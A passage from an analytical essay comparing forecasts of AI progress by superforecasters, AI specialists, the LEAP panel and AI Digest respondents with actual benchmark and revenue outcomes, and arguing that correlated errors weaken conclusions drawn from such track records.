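| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

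The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters much more.

Over all 38 questions, however, the specialists had no clear advantage. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Specialists did worse than superforecasters on some questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, but specialists did so by more.

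In both fields, the specialists expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Some of the AI specialists' success may come from a general tendency to expect a lot from one's own field, since people who choose a field probably tend to believe in it. A couple of climate questions are too few to establish this.

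The superforecasters still had their general skill. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants, including superforecasters, failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities. Starting from base rates works well for such questions, but it worked badly for the AI benchmarks.

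### LEAP's forecasts and the outcomes

LEAP, the institute's repeated survey, covers more recent progress. One of its panelists was Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and a long-standing member of the network. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compares the panel's forecasts, and several others, with what happened. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

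| Question | Median forecasts | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

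FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student several days. In the summer of 2025, only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to reach 90% on it by 2030, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. AI passed that level more than three years early.

The miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, is less dramatic than it looks in percentages because, as a reader of the institute's report pointed out, the hard set had only fifteen problems. The experts' forecast of 14% meant about two problems. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 then solved five. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight. Either result is far above the forecast.

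The time-horizon question runs until the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and all three groups expected it to roughly double by December. It roughly doubled when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, before the survey closed. Some panelists may have answered after seeing that result, which would make the forecasts look better than they were.

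Another apparent miss, on the use of AI at work, had more to do with the questionnaire. Most panelists expected generative AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. But the questionnaire gave all of them a starting figure of 2%, taken from an early version of a study. A later version implied about 4.1% for November 2024, so the starting figure was too low. If the 5.7% comes from the same series, the panelists also expected too much growth, since they predicted that the share would double and it grew by only about 40%.

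### Who underestimated most

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the last 18 months of progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were almost the only ones who overestimated it, by a little.

The direction of the forecasters' error is better established than which group was most wrong. In LEAP's first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress. By the spring of 2026 that difference had largely disappeared. It is fair to say that superforecasters did worst in the 2022 tournament, but less certain that they did worst over the past year.

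Network members on the panel may also have raised the experts' forecasts. About 28% of the LEAP experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. The definition was deliberately broad and also counted anybody working on AI safety. When the institute gave experts with these ties less weight, its overall results barely changed. They are therefore unlikely to have had much effect on the typical forecast, though a median can stay nearly the same even when a minority holds quite different views. Separate accuracy scores for experts with and without these ties would be more informative.

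Todd's verdict on company leaders is generous. He suggests that readers would have done pretty well if they had expected events promised within six months to take six to 18 months, but 18 months is three times as long as promised. The leaders' boldest claims, that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029, are also mostly unresolved. And leaders can see models that outsiders can't, so a good record on next year's products partly comes from describing what their companies had already built.

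Todd has some stake in the result. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. But he also faults his own forecasts, such as the 7% chance he gave AI of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by the end of 2027. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026, though full validation could take years.

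If that solution holds, nearly everybody underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. LEAP's median expert gave the same achievement a 60% chance by 2040, and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve problems of this kind until around 2054. Todd also underestimated this progress, though he was closer than they were on other questions.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

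Some forecasters in the network predicted more progress than occurred. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared events with *AI 2027*, their April 2025 scenario, and judged that progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the world would be about two to five months behind the scenario after 16 months.

This is an impressive result for a scenario that many people would have called extreme, but its authors graded it themselves. It also underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

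A scenario can run somewhat ahead of actual events even if its authors' medians were not too early. *AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely. If a forecaster thinks AGI will probably come soon but might take many decades, the possible long delays make the median later than the most likely date.

A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, allows a broader test. Around the start of 2025 it collected forecasts from 421 people, recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The Epoch AI article *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes such views as fairly common in the AI safety community.

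| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
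| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath row shows the sharpest contrast with the outside groups. These respondents expected 40% by the end of 2025. Most of LEAP's panelists forecast less than Todd's 32% for the end of 2026, even though they answered half a year later than these respondents and about a date a year further off.

The near-perfect median was partly luck, though. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. People who answered before the announcement were much too low, and those who answered afterwards were somewhat too high, so their errors offset each other. The announcement moved all the later forecasts at once because they started from OpenAI's own figure. The final score, however, came from Epoch, and o3 scored at most about 19%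 in Epoch's tests.

Well-known members of the network ranked high among individual respondents. Ajeya Cotra came third. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff members Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Among the 138 people who answered before o3, Kokotajlo came eighth. The project names only staff who agreed to share their results, so these rankings may overstate how well its staff did. Vollmer, Larsen and Kokotajlo each did worst, relative to other respondents, on a question where he had expected AI to improve faster than it did.

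The network's forecasts have missed in the other direction too. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the author lowered his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated before 2028, partly because 2025 hadn't brought the unusually fast progress he had thought plausible. By March 2026, a forecaster for Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter Cotra co-founded, thought a January time-horizon forecast was already clearly too conservative (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). So the network's members expected too much progress in some periods and too little in others, whereas the outside groups nearly always underestimated AI progress when they were wrong.

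### Many questions, few tests

A forecaster who beats the others on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon seems to have won three times. But the answers to all three depended heavily on how fast AI improved. If g is the true pace of progress and gᵢ is the pace that forecaster i assumed, the error on a question is roughly

error = b × (gᵢ − g) + v

Here b is how strongly the answer depends on the pace, and v covers everything specific to that question. Because gᵢ − g is the same for every question, a forecaster who assumes too slow a pace will give answers that are too low on nearly all of them.

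Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue or fall back to its earlier rate. He placed many of his forecasts about halfway between the two rates. The faster trend continued, and anyone who had simply assumed it would did well on most benchmarks at once.

A forecaster could get several related questions right with little skill. Suppose eight questions each have a fast answer and a slow answer. Someone who tosses a coin for each question has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right. But if a single trend makes the correct answers all fast or all slow, someone who tosses one coin and gives the same answer to every question has a 1 in 2 chance.

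Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite strongly correlated, perhaps because they all depend on one underlying ability. The formula for the effective number of forecasters also applies to questions. If a forecaster's errors on twenty questions have a correlation of 0.7, those questions give only as much information as 20/14.3, or about 1.4, independent questions.

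The tournament's four AI questions show how much this matters. The specialists gave the actual outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65. Someone who initially thought either group equally likely to understand AI progress better would then be more than 98% sure that the specialists did. If the four questions amount to one test, the ratio is only about 2.8, and that person would be about 74% sure. The right figure is presumably somewhere in between, because a reading test and a mathematics Olympiad don't measure quite the same thing.

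Forecasters can also make the same mistake when they convert a rate of progress into a predicted benchmark score. Todd had not fully appreciated that when a score is low, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who expect a score of 10% to rise next to 12% instead of 20% will underestimate scores on every new benchmark in the same way, even if they are right about the underlying trend.

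*AI forecasting two years in* (2023) provides evidence from a separate, earlier round of forecasts for MATH and MMLU, which its author had commissioned from a forecasting company and scored in 2022. The results were in the far upper tail of what the forecasters had predicted. Since forecasts were too low before 2022 and again after 2024, bad luck with one trend is a less convincing explanation. The experts the author knew had also underestimated progress in the first round, so it gives little reason to favour experts over generalists.

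A few questions depend less on the pace of AI. The AI Digest's respondents expected far more public concern about technology than there was. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. These questions test forecasts of how AI will change society more directly, and forecasters close to the network have not stood out for their accuracy on them.

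### Superforecasters as a standard of comparison

On resolved questions about AI progress where superforecasters and the network disagreed, the superforecasters were usually further from the outcome. At least part of the gap between their AGI dates and the network's may therefore be their own error. This counts against treating superforecasters as neutral and reading the gap as a measure of the network's bias.

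The outside groups' errors were also correlated. The typical expert was too low on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, and the typical member of the public was too low on FrontierMath. The superforecasters were too low on revenue and on all four of the tournament's AI questions. Independent errors would mostly have cancelled out in the median. Taking the median in the tournament did improve accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, but the shared error remained.

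None of this makes the network's estimates independent. Its members follow the same trend lines, so many of them were right together when those lines continued. They also shared an error about revenue. The AI Digest let respondents add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Across the seven questions, these ranges contained the answer 77% of the time on average, close to the intended 80%, but for revenue they did so only 58% of the time. With 111 ranges, that share would rarely fall below about 72% if respondents were well calibrated and their errors were independent. The median forecast was barely half the true figure, so most of the ranges that missed were presumably too low.

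Part of this error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But even if respondents had started from the right figure and expected revenue to triple, they would have reached only $19 billion.

Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks is also a poor guide to who is right about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate. Those with later dates scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). This suggests that someone can predict next year's scores well and still hold almost any view about when AGI will arrive. Both groups had volunteered for a survey aimed at people interested in AI, so the result doesn't compare the network with outsiders.

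A date for AGI also depends on what benchmark scores mean. According to Epoch AI, much of the difference between Eli Lifland's and Ege Erdil's timelines comes from how far each trusts benchmarks as a sign of progress towards HLMI. RE-Bench's tasks, for example, are much cleaner than real AI research. Even if a model passed every benchmark in this section on schedule, that wouldn't show which of the two is right.

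The institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term dangers. It didn't report the same comparison for AGI dates, which would be more useful for judging timeline estimates.

The tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030, when it resolves its question on whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI specialists 9%, though probably only about five specialists answered. If Bostrom does affirm it, the specialists will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. Otherwise, the result will be hardly any evidence in the superforecasters' favor, since they gave it 99% and the specialists gave it 91%.
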